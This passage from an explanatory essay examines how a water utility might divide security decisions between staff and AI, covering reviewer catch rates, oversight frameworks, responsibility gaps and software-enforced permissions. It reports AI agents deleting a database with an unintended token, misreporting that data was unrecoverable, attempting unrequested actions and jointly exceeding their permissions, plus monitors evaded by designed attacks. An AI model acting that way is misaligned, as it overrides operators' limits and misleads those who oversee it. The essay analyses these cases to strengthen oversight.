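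The catch rates are invented, but the programmers' rates of 28% and 51% suggest that they aren't unrealistically low. An average also doesn't show which errors people catch. Dissanayake's programmers fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent defects, depending on the task, so the eight errors that reviewers miss could well be the hardest to see.

The last row matters too, because refusing good advice has a cost. Ignoring the reviewers' pay, review is worthwhile if

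p × c × L > (1 − p) × r × C

where p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers catch, L the loss from one that gets through, r the share of sound advice they reject, and C the cost of rejecting it. If L is $20,000, catching 12 errors saves $240,000 a week. Spread over 49 wrongly rejected recommendations, that is about $4,900 each. A rejection that only means repeating some analysis would cost much less than this. A rejection that leaves a known security hole open could easily cost more, and then the review would do more harm than good. At the higher volume, the break-even cost falls to about $2,400.

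### Which remedies help?

One remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's. Ghanem argues that someone who reads the AI's conclusion first can no longer check it independently. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to make people think for themselves in *To Trust or to Think*. In one, participants made a decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. The designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants disliked the most effective ones. The utility's engineer could list the connections she thinks are necessary before opening the AI's list of 38. This would take her about a day, which is reasonable for the network split but impossible for 1,000 recommendations a week.

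In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and her co-authors found that explaining the AI's output made no significant difference, but in their 2026 review they found that people gained more from AI when its output came with an explanation. The later result is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways. It also compares people using AI with people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform the AI alone. The engineer would probably benefit more from evidence she can check, such as the log entries behind each connection.

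A second AI model can check far more than a person can. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI on sorting security alerts and found that asking it to review its own work within the same conversation could introduce new errors. Missed attacks fell from 40.4% to 3.1% with a redesigned version that states its conclusion, has it examined in a separate context and requires stronger evidence before closing an alert. The separate examination may not account for the whole drop, because several things changed at once. The alerts also came from public datasets instead of a live network. The researchers still recommend human review for high-impact decisions, and a second model may share some of the first one's weaknesses, as Ghanem's covariance term describes.

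Showing reviewers their mistakes may help, at least briefly. The programmers improved after seeing their first-round results, although practice could explain part of that. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent's code had failed visibly in the task just before, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The samples are small, but alertness seems to fade quickly.

Planting a few known errors each month might therefore do little to keep the utility's reviewers alert, but it would let the utility measure how many they catch. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio above one means the reviewer tends to overlook the same things as the AI.

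Workload limits make intuitive sense but have had little direct testing. The programmers in Dissanayake's study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair. A limit is also expensive, because allowing ten minutes for each of 5,000 recommendations would take about 21 reviewers instead of four. The water company would more likely let some recommendations through unread, so the advice from He and colleagues to decide in advance which ones is sensible.

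Dividing the work may be a better use of scarce reviewers. In the 2026 review, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though this finding is exploratory too. The AI could trace every connection in the logs while the engineer phoned the suppliers to ask which connections they still used.

### Can a duty to review make things worse?

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies algorithms in government, thinks that such remedies miss a deeper problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then do harm by making it acceptable to use faulty algorithms without fixing them. Officials and the public get a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and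 its supplier can blame the human reviewer, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* calls this sort of review "procedural theater".

The utility's board might reject the AI reviewer because it sometimes invents connections, then accept it once the supplier promises that an engineer will approve every recommendation. The tool would be just as unreliable as before. If the engineer caught 30% of its errors, the other 70% would still get through, so the promise would have done much more to persuade the board than to protect the water.

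Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopts the algorithm.

Imperfect review still prevents harm, and a utility that has already decided to use AI should keep a review that catches 12 of 20 serious errors. But this doesn't answer Green's point about the decision to adopt AI. When the board approved the tool, it should have assumed that eight serious errors a week would get through, and it probably assumed none would.

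Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green, accept that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability and that bad oversight creates an illusion of control. They judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, and they don't rely on one person catching each error as it appears. Someone else can study weeks of output for patterns and have the system retrained or redesigned, and a compliance officer can enforce the rules that apply to it. This is better than relying on a lone reviewer, but they still concede much of Green's case, since an organisation would need evidence of reduced harm before it could call its oversight effective.

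A stronger objection is that Green's test could be too strict if it applies only to the new system. The utility's existing reviews, done by tired people without AI, also miss errors, and nobody has measured how many. A board that demanded proof only from the AI arrangement might keep a worse process for years. A fair comparison would plant test errors in both processes and measure how many get through each.

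Organisations would also avoid much of the false security if they recorded what people checked. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) do this in *More Effort or a Different Model?*, their study of AI code reviewers. They disclose that an AI agent computed the statistics and drafted the text, that each of them checked 30 of the 90 software patches, and that nobody checked one set of the AI's classifications. They still take full responsibility for the paper. If the minutes of the utility's meeting stated that the engineer had confirmed 12 of the 38 connections by phone, the board would know that it was relying on the AI alone for the other 26.

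## Should some of these decisions be handed to AI?

In one experiment, programmers missed between half and three-quarters of the silent defects in an AI agent's code, yet at most organisations those programmers would still have had the final word. If people check AI advice this poorly, perhaps the AI should make some of the decisions itself. There are three serious positions on this, and they would treat the water utility's three recommendations quite differently:

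| Position | Splitting the network | Postponing the patch | Cutting remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| People keep every consequential decision | The general manager decides | The operations director decides on each delay | The night operator approves each cut |
| Consequence and reversibility determine who decides | The general manager decides | Software approves short delays on stated conditions | Software cuts access, and the operator can restore it |
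| AI decides within limits, and its owner or supplier pays for harm | AI picks a layout within a budget and safety rules | AI weighs the two risks and sets the date | AI decides when to cut access and when to restore it |

Consequential decisions are rare enough that people can keep making all of them. The utility might redesign its network once a decade and accept a serious risk a few times a year, so its managers can spend a week thinking about each decision. A person can also refuse for a reason that isn't in the data. While managers in different towns make different mistakes, a thousand utilities that use the same AI model could all make the same one. Ghanem points out that this uniformity helps attackers, since a trick that fools one copy of a model works on the others.

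Those who would delegate decisions according to how serious and reversible they are reply that most decisions are small and that staff can undo many of them. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it limits the harm an error can do. He would let software block a suspicious source without approval if the block expires automatically, but would have a person approve any change to the code that controls logins. He also cites the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which allowed no human help. The competing systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found, at about $152 per task. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software. No running service depended on the results, so the contest is better evidence for letting AI search for flaws than for letting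 it change a live plant.

Goujon recommends letting AI make some decisions under set rules. If AI may only advise, he argues, people remain the bottleneck and the organisation gets only part of the benefit. If AI acts without a framework, the bottleneck disappears, but the risk grows and responsibility is diluted. He imagines an online shop that slows down under heavy traffic, where engineers take 30 to 45 minutes to find and fix the fault and AI agents take 45 seconds. These times are illustrative, not measured. Goujon is chief technology officer of IBM's consulting arm in France, which has a commercial interest in such projects.

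The bottleneck is real in some places. Goujon explains that human planners can't cope with large computer systems because traffic concentrates on a few services, passes through long chains and takes different routes from one request to the next. A waterworks with a few dozen machines hardly has this problem. Limiting AI to advice would do the utility little harm on the network split, where nine months of work follow the decision anyway, but a lot during an intrusion at 3 a.m. Goujon's first dead end therefore applies much more to fast or numerous decisions than to slow and rare ones.

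### Letting the payer choose

People who favour the third position would stop arguing about who decides better and make the owner or supplier pay for all the harm. The payer then has a reason to find out. Suppose the utility compares two ways of handling intrusions, with these yearly costs:

| | People decide | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time and delay | $300,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm to customers | $100,000 | $400,000 |
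| Total | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| Cost to the utility if it pays for a quarter of the harm | $325,000 | $150,000 |

A utility that pays for all the harm keeps people in charge, which is also better for the town. If a new AI model then halves the harm from AI decisions to $200,000, the total cost of those decisions falls to $250,000 and the utility switches to AI. A regulator doesn't have to rewrite any rules for this to happen, as it would with a fixed list of human-only decisions.

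But in the last row, where the payment is incomplete, the utility chooses AI even though the town is worse off. Incomplete payment is likely. A utility with only $12 million can't pay for a $50 million disaster, so a 1% annual chance of one costs the town $500,000 a year on average and the utility at most $120,000. Compulsory insurance could close much of that gap. Victims also have to prove their case. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, note that the Air Canada passenger won because the harm was discrete, the victim was identifiable, the cause was simple and a competent tribunal was available. They think these conditions rarely occur together. Customers who fell ill over several weeks, after a chain of software decisions by three suppliers, would find it much harder to prove their case.

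### Do people decide better?

The most common argument for leaving these decisions to people is that they are more competent than AI, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six AI models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Hand-graded scores averaged 82% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a system that might have to choose between its own network layout and an engineer's.

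These scores will probably be out of date soon. Only a month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported a top average of 65% on the same kind of tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch's staff are also a demanding comparison, whereas at a small utility the alternative to AI may be one engineer with forty firewall rules to approve before the weekend.

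AI has already corrected experts on problems that have a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested models on research calculations in theoretical physics, and GPT-6 Astra failed only one of 50 under the more realistic of two test conditions. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and Astra had been right in every one of these cases. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also found errors in 30 of 50 expert-written questions in another physics test. After corrections, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 61% to 87%.

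If those experts had held a veto, they would have rejected correct answers. They discovered their mistakes because anyone can recheck a calculation. When a test can settle a question, human competence is a weak reason not to let a machine decide. It is a stronger reason in questions of judgment, such as the 90-day delay.

The argument that AI lacks the competence to decide therefore weakens fastest as AI improves, though unevenly. Improvement may also make human review harder. In the physics test, weaker models made some errors that an expert would have spotted at once, whereas Anthropic's Opus made subtle ones. Better models may make fewer errors, but reviewers may miss a larger share of them.

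### Knowing the plant

The night operator knows that one valve sticks in cold weather and that a dialysis clinic needs a phone call before the water pressure drops. If nobody has written this down, the AI can't take it into account. Software architects have the same problem. One told van Heesch and colleagues that a one-line request usually makes the AI do "weird stuff", because it fills the gaps with its own assumptions. Another builds the first feature or two by hand because teaching the AI what the code should look like would otherwise take too long.

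Both architects fixed this by supplying the missing knowledge, one through a detailed plan and the other through examples. The utility could do the same by putting the valve and the clinic in its maintenance records, where the AI could find them even when the operator is off duty. Recording more of what staff know weakens this argument more than a cleverer model does. The argument probably won't disappear, because people often remember such a detail only when an odd proposal reminds them of it.

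The operator's local knowledge is a good reason to ask them before closing a connection. But an AI system or a manager could make the decision after taking the operator's answer into account, so local knowledge isn't by itself a reason to let the operator decide.

### Whose risk is it?

If AI became better than anyone at predicting the effects of each choice, it might correctly estimate that looser rules on remote access would save $90,000 a year and add a one in 5,000 yearly chance of a chlorine poisoning. The town would still have to decide whether the savings were worth the risk. Similarly, a surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, no matter how much more the surgeon knows about the operation.

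This argument is about who is entitled to choose, so better AI does not weaken it. Ghanem reserves the specification for people on similar grounds, arguing that it belongs to whoever the system is for, even though they may be wrong.

It gives the utility's managers only limited support, because the customers drink the water and the general manager may live in another town. If a manager sets the level of risk without consulting anyone, the customers have no more say than if an AI system had set it. A promise of compensation doesn't give them a say either, since it pays people after they fall ill without having asked them beforehand. The US military's rule that a representative of the users must agree to serious risks comes closer, as does Green's proposal that the public have a say before an agency adopts an algorithm.

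The elected council could, for example, publish the highest yearly chance of a poisoning it will accept and vote on that limit again every few years. No one would want to consult the town about each firewall rule. Once the council has set the limit, software could apply it, although someone would have to check that the software's risk estimates were good enough for the limit to mean anything.

The same right could also support using AI. If automatic chlorine control caused fewer illnesses than human control, the customers might well choose it, and a manager who then insisted on human control would expose them to more risk against their wishes.

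### Is there always someone who can answer?

Accountability involves both explaining a decision and bearing its consequences. AI may become good at explaining, although the Replit agent wrongly reported that nobody could restore the deleted data. Medsker and Virmani want logs made at the moment of action because a system that caused harm can invent an explanation afterwards. However capable an AI system becomes, it can't bear the consequences as a person can, because it has no licence or savings to lose.

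Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual describes what to expect, so the operator is responsible for the results of normal use. If a product does something its manual doesn't cover, as when a candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

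A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One day they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lifts had changed their own settings, and the building's owner had no control over those settings. Matthias concludes that blaming either of them would be unjust.

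He rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert verify each result. One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. If an expert were always available to check such a program, nobody would need it. He adds that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. He also notes that society already spreads the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault through insurance and taxes. That could compensate the utility's customers, but nobody would learn from it what to do differently.

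Unlike those lifts, many of today's AI models do not change between updates. But their developers still can't tell from a model's internal numbers what it will do, which Matthias also regarded as a loss of control.

The usual reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. Wood (2024), writing about autonomous weapons, argues that in almost all cases one or more people will be "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying them and for everything that follows. Medsker and Virmani say much the same of AI agents. When an agent "decides" to delete a database, people have defined the permissions it uses, designed its training and authorised its deployment.

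Choosing to install the lifts is not the same as controlling what they do on a given day, as Matthias could object, but people are often responsible for outcomes they chose not to control. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result. Similarly, if the operations director knowingly connects an unpredictable system to the chlorine pumps, the director has chosen the unpredictability too. This argument is less convincing when the director had no way of learning what the system might do, for instance because the supplier did not disclose its failures. So the responsibility gap is probably narrower than Matthias thought, and its size depends largely on what the people who deploy a system could have known.

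### Signing what you can't follow

The coin example comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They wanted to make precise a phrase that diplomats and campaigners were using in debates about autonomous weapons. Mere presence doesn't amount to control, they argue, since a person may only be pressing a button when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions:

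- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. If either were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person also understands that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects.

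Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. People can exercise control from a distance and in advance, so the account is compatible with delegation.

Suppose the AI reviewer proposes a set of firewall rules based on a statistical analysis that the utility's engineer can't follow. The supplier's test results look good, and she signs.

Tracking may fail without anyone noticing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. The AI reviewer might likewise be treating busy connections as necessary. If so, it would cut the emergency link to the chlorine alarm, which carries almost no traffic outside an emergency. The engineer can test for this without following the analysis. She could alter a copy of the logs so that a vital connection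 looks quiet and a useless one looks busy, then check whether the proposed rules change when they shouldn't.

Tracing fails less obviously, because no single person both knows where the system tends to go wrong and accepts responsibility for its use. The engineer knows that people will blame her if the rules are wrong, but she doesn't know the system's weaknesses. The supplier's developers do, but they assume that whoever signs will catch anything serious. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the same combination leaves a responsibility gap in an army, even though nobody intended any misuse. The army's programmers know a weapon's limits but don't feel responsible for its use, while its commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. At the utility, the signature would also hide the gap, since the file would record that a qualified engineer had taken responsibility.

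She can close it without being able to reproduce the analysis, because the condition concerns what the system can do, not every step of its reasoning. She would need to learn from the supplier where the system fails, run tests like the one with the altered logs, and work out what would happen at the plant if the rules were wrong. She could then honestly sign a statement that she had tested the system and judged it fit for this use, though North Carolina's licensing board would still want her to be able to reproduce the result. If the supplier won't tell her enough, she should refuse to sign. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers must make such checks possible, so a supplier that prevented them would share the responsibility.

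Matthias writes that test results don't settle who is responsible, because a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, doesn't rule out errors. This seems too strict, because officials who accept a 2% risk also approve something that may go wrong. They are responsible for taking the risk, provided they knew roughly how large it was and had the authority to take it.

A decision can meet both conditions and still be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under full human control while pursuing a bad goal. They also leave open how reliably a system must respond to human reasons, so someone still has to set that standard for the chlorine pumps.

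### A judge from outside the system

The remaining argument for having a person decide is independence. If the same AI system proposes the firewall rules and decides whether they are acceptable, it is reviewing its own work.

The checker doesn't have to be human, since people with similar training also tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and again found many shared failures. Letting three versions vote still reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

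AI models may become less able to provide independent checks on each other as they improve. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues, who found that the errors of different models grow more alike as the models become more capable. This strengthens the case for a different kind of check, such as a conventional tool or a person who hasn't yet seen the AI's answer.

Ghanem concludes that people keep three functions even after machines take over whatever they can do well: deciding what the system should do, answering for it, and stopping it as a last resort. None of these requires a person to approve individual actions. For the first, he cites the same experiment, where the agents' shared failures were concentrated in the difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. A majority vote among more AI versions can't settle what an unclear instruction meant, so the owner has to. People stay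 accountable because current law makes them so, though he concedes that a country could decide otherwise. For the last-resort stop, he argues that an attacker who corrupts an AI model also corrupts every check that runs on it, so the power to stop it has to come from outside the model. A simple automatic device could trigger the stop, but someone has to choose its thresholds and decide to trust it.

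The right to stop the AI is much less useful at a waterworks if nobody there can run the plant without it, because the town still needs water when the software isn't running. Ghanem wrote his scheme for software and says that physical systems, where staff often can't undo an action, need separate treatment. The utility should therefore delegate more cautiously than a software company would. It could reasonably let AI block a suspicious login for an hour, since the operator can lift the block. But the operator should still approve any chlorine dose outside the agreed range, because the dose can't be undone once people have drunk the water.

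## How can an organisation write the division down so that it holds?

The night operator, the AI supplier and the next general manager can follow the utility's division of decisions only if somebody writes it down. Researchers at CSET found 7,741 recommendations on governing AI in 52 guidance documents and condensed them to 258. Even so, *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes a large gap between recommendation and practice, which it attributes partly to the many documents that set goals without explaining how to reach them. Two schemes from 2026 are specific enough for the utility to fill in.

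### Capability and permission levels

In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues proposed a scheme that rates what an agent is able to do from C1 to C5 and what it is allowed to do from A1 to A5.

| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What it may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or return a result when called | Carry out one task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | Advise, while people take every action |
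| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person defines | Carry out multi-step work under supervision, with approval, a way to undo each step or other safeguards |
| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work towards a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each action |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Make and carry out decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

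In the company's own cases, the criteria that matter most are whether someone can check the output against an independent source and undo the action. Its data-engineering agent, which finds gaps in drilling-sensor data and starts jobs to fill them, does well on both because staff can compare the result with the original records and reverse a job. The company rates the agent C4 but permits only A3, because an unsupervised job could corrupt other data.

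A second system advises engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It searches databases, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes, which makes it C3. No outside record shows whether the system's interpretation is right, and nobody can undo a wrong size once the equipment is down the well. The company therefore keeps the system at A2, advice only.

Zheng and colleagues argue that an error at A2 is only a flawed recommendation, which a human reviewer can catch. This is hard to reconcile with their reason for choosing A2, which was that nobody can check the output against an independent record.

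The capability ceiling also works badly for simple devices. The utility's intrusion alarm recognises patterns, so it is probably C1, and the highest permission for C1 is A1. Read literally, the scheme would forbid cutting remote access automatically, and probably the relays that protect power lines too. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tightly constrained scope. This suits the alarm better but contradicts the ceiling. The utility could sensibly keep the two criteria and drop the ceiling for devices that do one thing.

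Both systems are in use, so the levels describe real decisions. But the company added the levels to an older review process, which has run for two years, and Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation of the levels to future work. Nobody has yet shown that different reviewers would assign the same level to the same system, or that the levels prevent accidents.

### What overseers must know, decide and record

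The oversight framework from Gaube and colleagues covers the people around the AI system. An overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. Monitoring works only if the overseer receives the right information, notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill, an accurate picture of the situation and the willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the time available. The organisation uses a template to describe all of this in writing, including the rules for deciding and the reasons that overseers must record for a later audit.

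The utility's alarm doesn't meet these conditions if the night operator's screen shows only that session 14 looks abnormal, because the operator can't interpret that information. The screen would also have to show the technician's name and the repair they logged beside the alarm. Even then, the operator may not be able to phone the technician while dealing with a burst main.

Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing out the roles usefully revealed that two official overseers could each leave the work to the other. But Gaube and colleagues had designed the template themselves, and they did not measure whether it reduces harm in a working organisation. In their hiring example, overseers also decide partly at "their own discretion", so an organisation can complete the template and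 still be vague about how overseers should decide, which is the hardest part.

### The full allocation for the water utility

The utility can use *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, for the substance of the three decisions. Before an owner connects anything to a control network, the guidance asks for a business case that names a senior risk owner and states the purpose, the tolerable risk, the effects of a compromise and any new dependencies. It also recommends setting risk thresholds at that stage, so that later reviewers have agreed limits to apply. An owner who chooses not to update a device creates what the guidance calls "self-established obsolescence". Network separation can help with obsolete equipment, but the guidance treats it as a temporary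 measure that needs an end date.

The last two rows of the table below follow *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft that proposes a standard record for each AI agent a financial firm uses. Each record has a period of validity and a list of changes that void it.

| | Network split | Postponed patch | Automatic cut |
|---|---|---|---|
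| What the AI supplies | A layout, 38 connections it considers necessary and the log entries behind each | The matching vulnerability, with the odds of an attack and of a failed installation | An alarm when a remote session looks hostile |
| Who checks it independently | The network engineer, who makes her own list first, then phones suppliers and inspects the cabinets | A second analyst, who confirms the vulnerability on the server itself | The security team, which stages intrusions and replays honest sessions |
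| Who decides | The general manager | The operations director, or the general manager if an intruder could reach the chlorine dosing | The operations director approves the rule, and the night operator decides when to restore access |
| What that person must see | The cost, the effect on repairs, the rejected options and the figures nobody could check | Both risks side by side, the temporary protections and the plan if the shutdown slips | Director: expected false alarms and missed intrusions. Operator: who is connected, for which repair |
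| What the utility records | The manager's reason in her own words, and which connections nobody checked | The risk, who would bear it, the conditions and the signature | Every alarm, cut and restoration, with the operator's reason |
| When the decision expires | After six months if work hasn't begun; the remaining risk comes up for review every three years | On day 90, with no automatic renewal | After six months |
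| What triggers a fresh decision | A new pumping station, or a connection missing from the list | Attacks on the vulnerability elsewhere, a failed protection or a later shutdown date | A new detection model, too many false alarms or a cut that delays an urgent repair |

Who decides about the patch depends on whether an intruder on the server could reach the chlorine dosing. The second analyst should establish this, because otherwise the operations director would be judging the limits of their own authority.

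The record should also describe specific checks. In an experiment with programmers, Dissanayake and colleagues found that those who missed silent defects had often run generic checks, or had seen evidence of the defect and misread it. An entry such as "Phoned the pump supplier, who stopped using this connection in 2023" shows what the engineer did and learned, whereas a later reader would learn very little from "Reviewed the AI's list".

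### The written order for the automatic cut

The automatic cut needs more detail than a table can hold, because software will act on it when nobody is there to interpret it. The operations director could sign an order like this:

1. The operations director owns this order. A successor must sign it again.
2. When the tested version of the detector raises an alarm, the gateway closes all remote connections to the controllers and alerts the night operator.
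3. The software may do nothing else. It has no means of changing a pump or chlorine setting, deleting data or closing the link that carries the chlorine alarm. Pumps and dosing continue under local control.
4. The night operator may restore access after phoning the technician on a number already on file. The operator may also turn off the automatic cut for up to four hours during an urgent repair, using a switch that works without the network. Neither step needs anyone's approval.
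5. If the operator does not respond within 15 minutes, the connections stay closed and the system phones the on-call manager.
6. Every three months the security team stages ten intrusions and replays 500 honest sessions. The detector fails if it catches fewer than seven of the ten or stops more than ten of the 500. Operators also run a pumping station by hand for one shift.
7. The order lapses after six months, or sooner if the detector fails a test, the supplier changes it or it gives more than five false alarms in a month. The alarm will still sound after that, but the operator will decide whether to cut access.

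The limits in rules 6 and 7 are loose enough that chance alone will rarely breach them. A detector that still catches 90% of intrusions and wrongly stops 1% of honest sessions would fail each part of the quarterly test about one time in 75. With about 20 false alarms a year, chance alone would exceed the monthly limit of five about once every twelve years. A limit of four would be exceeded about once every three years, and the director might soon start renewing the order without reading it.

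The shift by hand is included because utilities sometimes need to work that way. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* that some utilities took their systems offline and switched to manual operation during the July attacks on US water systems. Under the NCSC guidance, owners should have a clear and tested procedure for doing this.

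The same guidance suggests opening remote connections only when someone needs them, an option the AI reviewer did not raise. If the gateway admitted technicians only during a logged repair, an intruder with a stolen password would usually find it closed. The automatic cut would then matter less, so the director should consider this option before signing the order.

### When the named person can't really refuse

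A table can name the right person and still fail if that person has too many approvals to check each one carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of this so far. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

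Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so the utility's managers would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline over a session is more likely than that figure to apply to them, and it is a good reason to limit how many approvals one person gives in a day. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

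The utility could measure refusals, but a refusal rate is hard to interpret alone, because a manager who refuses 2% of proposals could be refusing the wrong ones. Claude Code's users approve 97% of single permission requests and reject 39% of the plans it presents. The high approval rate may be partly justified, since most commands are harmless, and people may reject a plan as a matter of taste. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

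Planting errors solves this problem because the organisation then knows which proposals are bad. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that AI companies report the share of deliberately flawed proposals that their staff override. Airport security in the US already projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the tester knows. Apollo found no published test of this kind on human reviewers at AI companies. It cautions that such tests probably overstate reviewers' performance, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

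Hsu and colleagues would use the results to correct the paperwork. If the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, the organisation should classify the AI system as less supervised than its settings suggest. Hsu and colleagues would also look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit a proposal.

A small utility will struggle to measure its engineer's catch rate reliably. If she catches six of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be between about 30% and 80%. Forty planted errors would narrow that to roughly 45% to 75%, but she may not see forty proposals in a year. Several utilities could pool their tests, although the result would describe their engineers in general and not her.

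Planted errors also don't show whether she has the power to refuse. To test that, the utility could log each refusal and what happened next, including whether a manager overruled her. It could also rehearse a refusal and see whether the project stops. These checks need few resources, but no published research appears to have tested them.

Writing "ask the operator" in the table can make the problem worse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant attempted seven actions that nobody had requested, such as reading private messages. Some participants approved or refused each action as it came up, while others first wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never". Those who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less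 of the unwanted behaviour than those who decided case by case.

The participants who wrote rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the assistant asked, they approved 133 of 199 unwanted actions. The "never" rules stopped all 31 actions they covered. The study used everyday tasks, and its comparison is not fully random because Yan later recruited extra participants only for the rule-writing group. It therefore offers the utility a fairly modest lesson. If the director already knows that software must never change the chlorine dose, the table should forbid it outright rather than leave the decision to a tired operator.

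The wording of a request matters too. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can undo the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files. In 31, the user had approved a command without being able to see its effect, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval. A request such as "Close the link to pumping station 4; you can reopen it in one minute" gives the operator far more information to judge by than a line of code does.

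### When the AI can do more than the table permits

The agent that erased PocketOS's database used a login token that no one had meant it to have. A rule in a document would not have stopped it. Each AI system at the utility should therefore have its own login, with limits that ordinary software enforces. The reviewer's login would only allow it to read logs, and the alarm's login would only allow it to close connections at the gateway. Hsu and colleagues count it as a failure whenever an agent's credentials permit a forbidden type of action, even one the agent has never taken, because the claim that the agent is under control is then false.

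Many organisations can't assume their tools work this way. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the commercial agents it reviewed largely lack fixed, software-enforced permissions and rely on the user's approval or on a second AI model. Users also loosen the limits. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

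A second AI model is a weaker barrier than a restricted login. Anthropic's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study and 7% of the attacks that Apollo designed to defeat it. Yan's classifier, which sorts an agent's tools by their consequences, let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. These figures come from different tests and aren't comparable. A correctly configured read-only login would have blocked every attempt to write.

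No trial compares utilities that enforce permissions this way with utilities that don't, but the way logins work and incidents such as PocketOS are enough to justify a measure that costs so little. Its main weakness is that permissions can be misconfigured, as Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage suggests. Somebody should therefore log in as each AI system once a month, on a test copy of the network, and try the forbidden actions.

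Those attempts should include combinations of agents because, as Hsu and colleagues point out, several agents can together do what none of them is allowed to do alone. The AI reviewer may be unable to edit the firewall directly, but if it can open a work ticket and another agent carries out tickets automatically, it can still change the firewall through that agent.

### When one AI writes the proposal and the evidence for it

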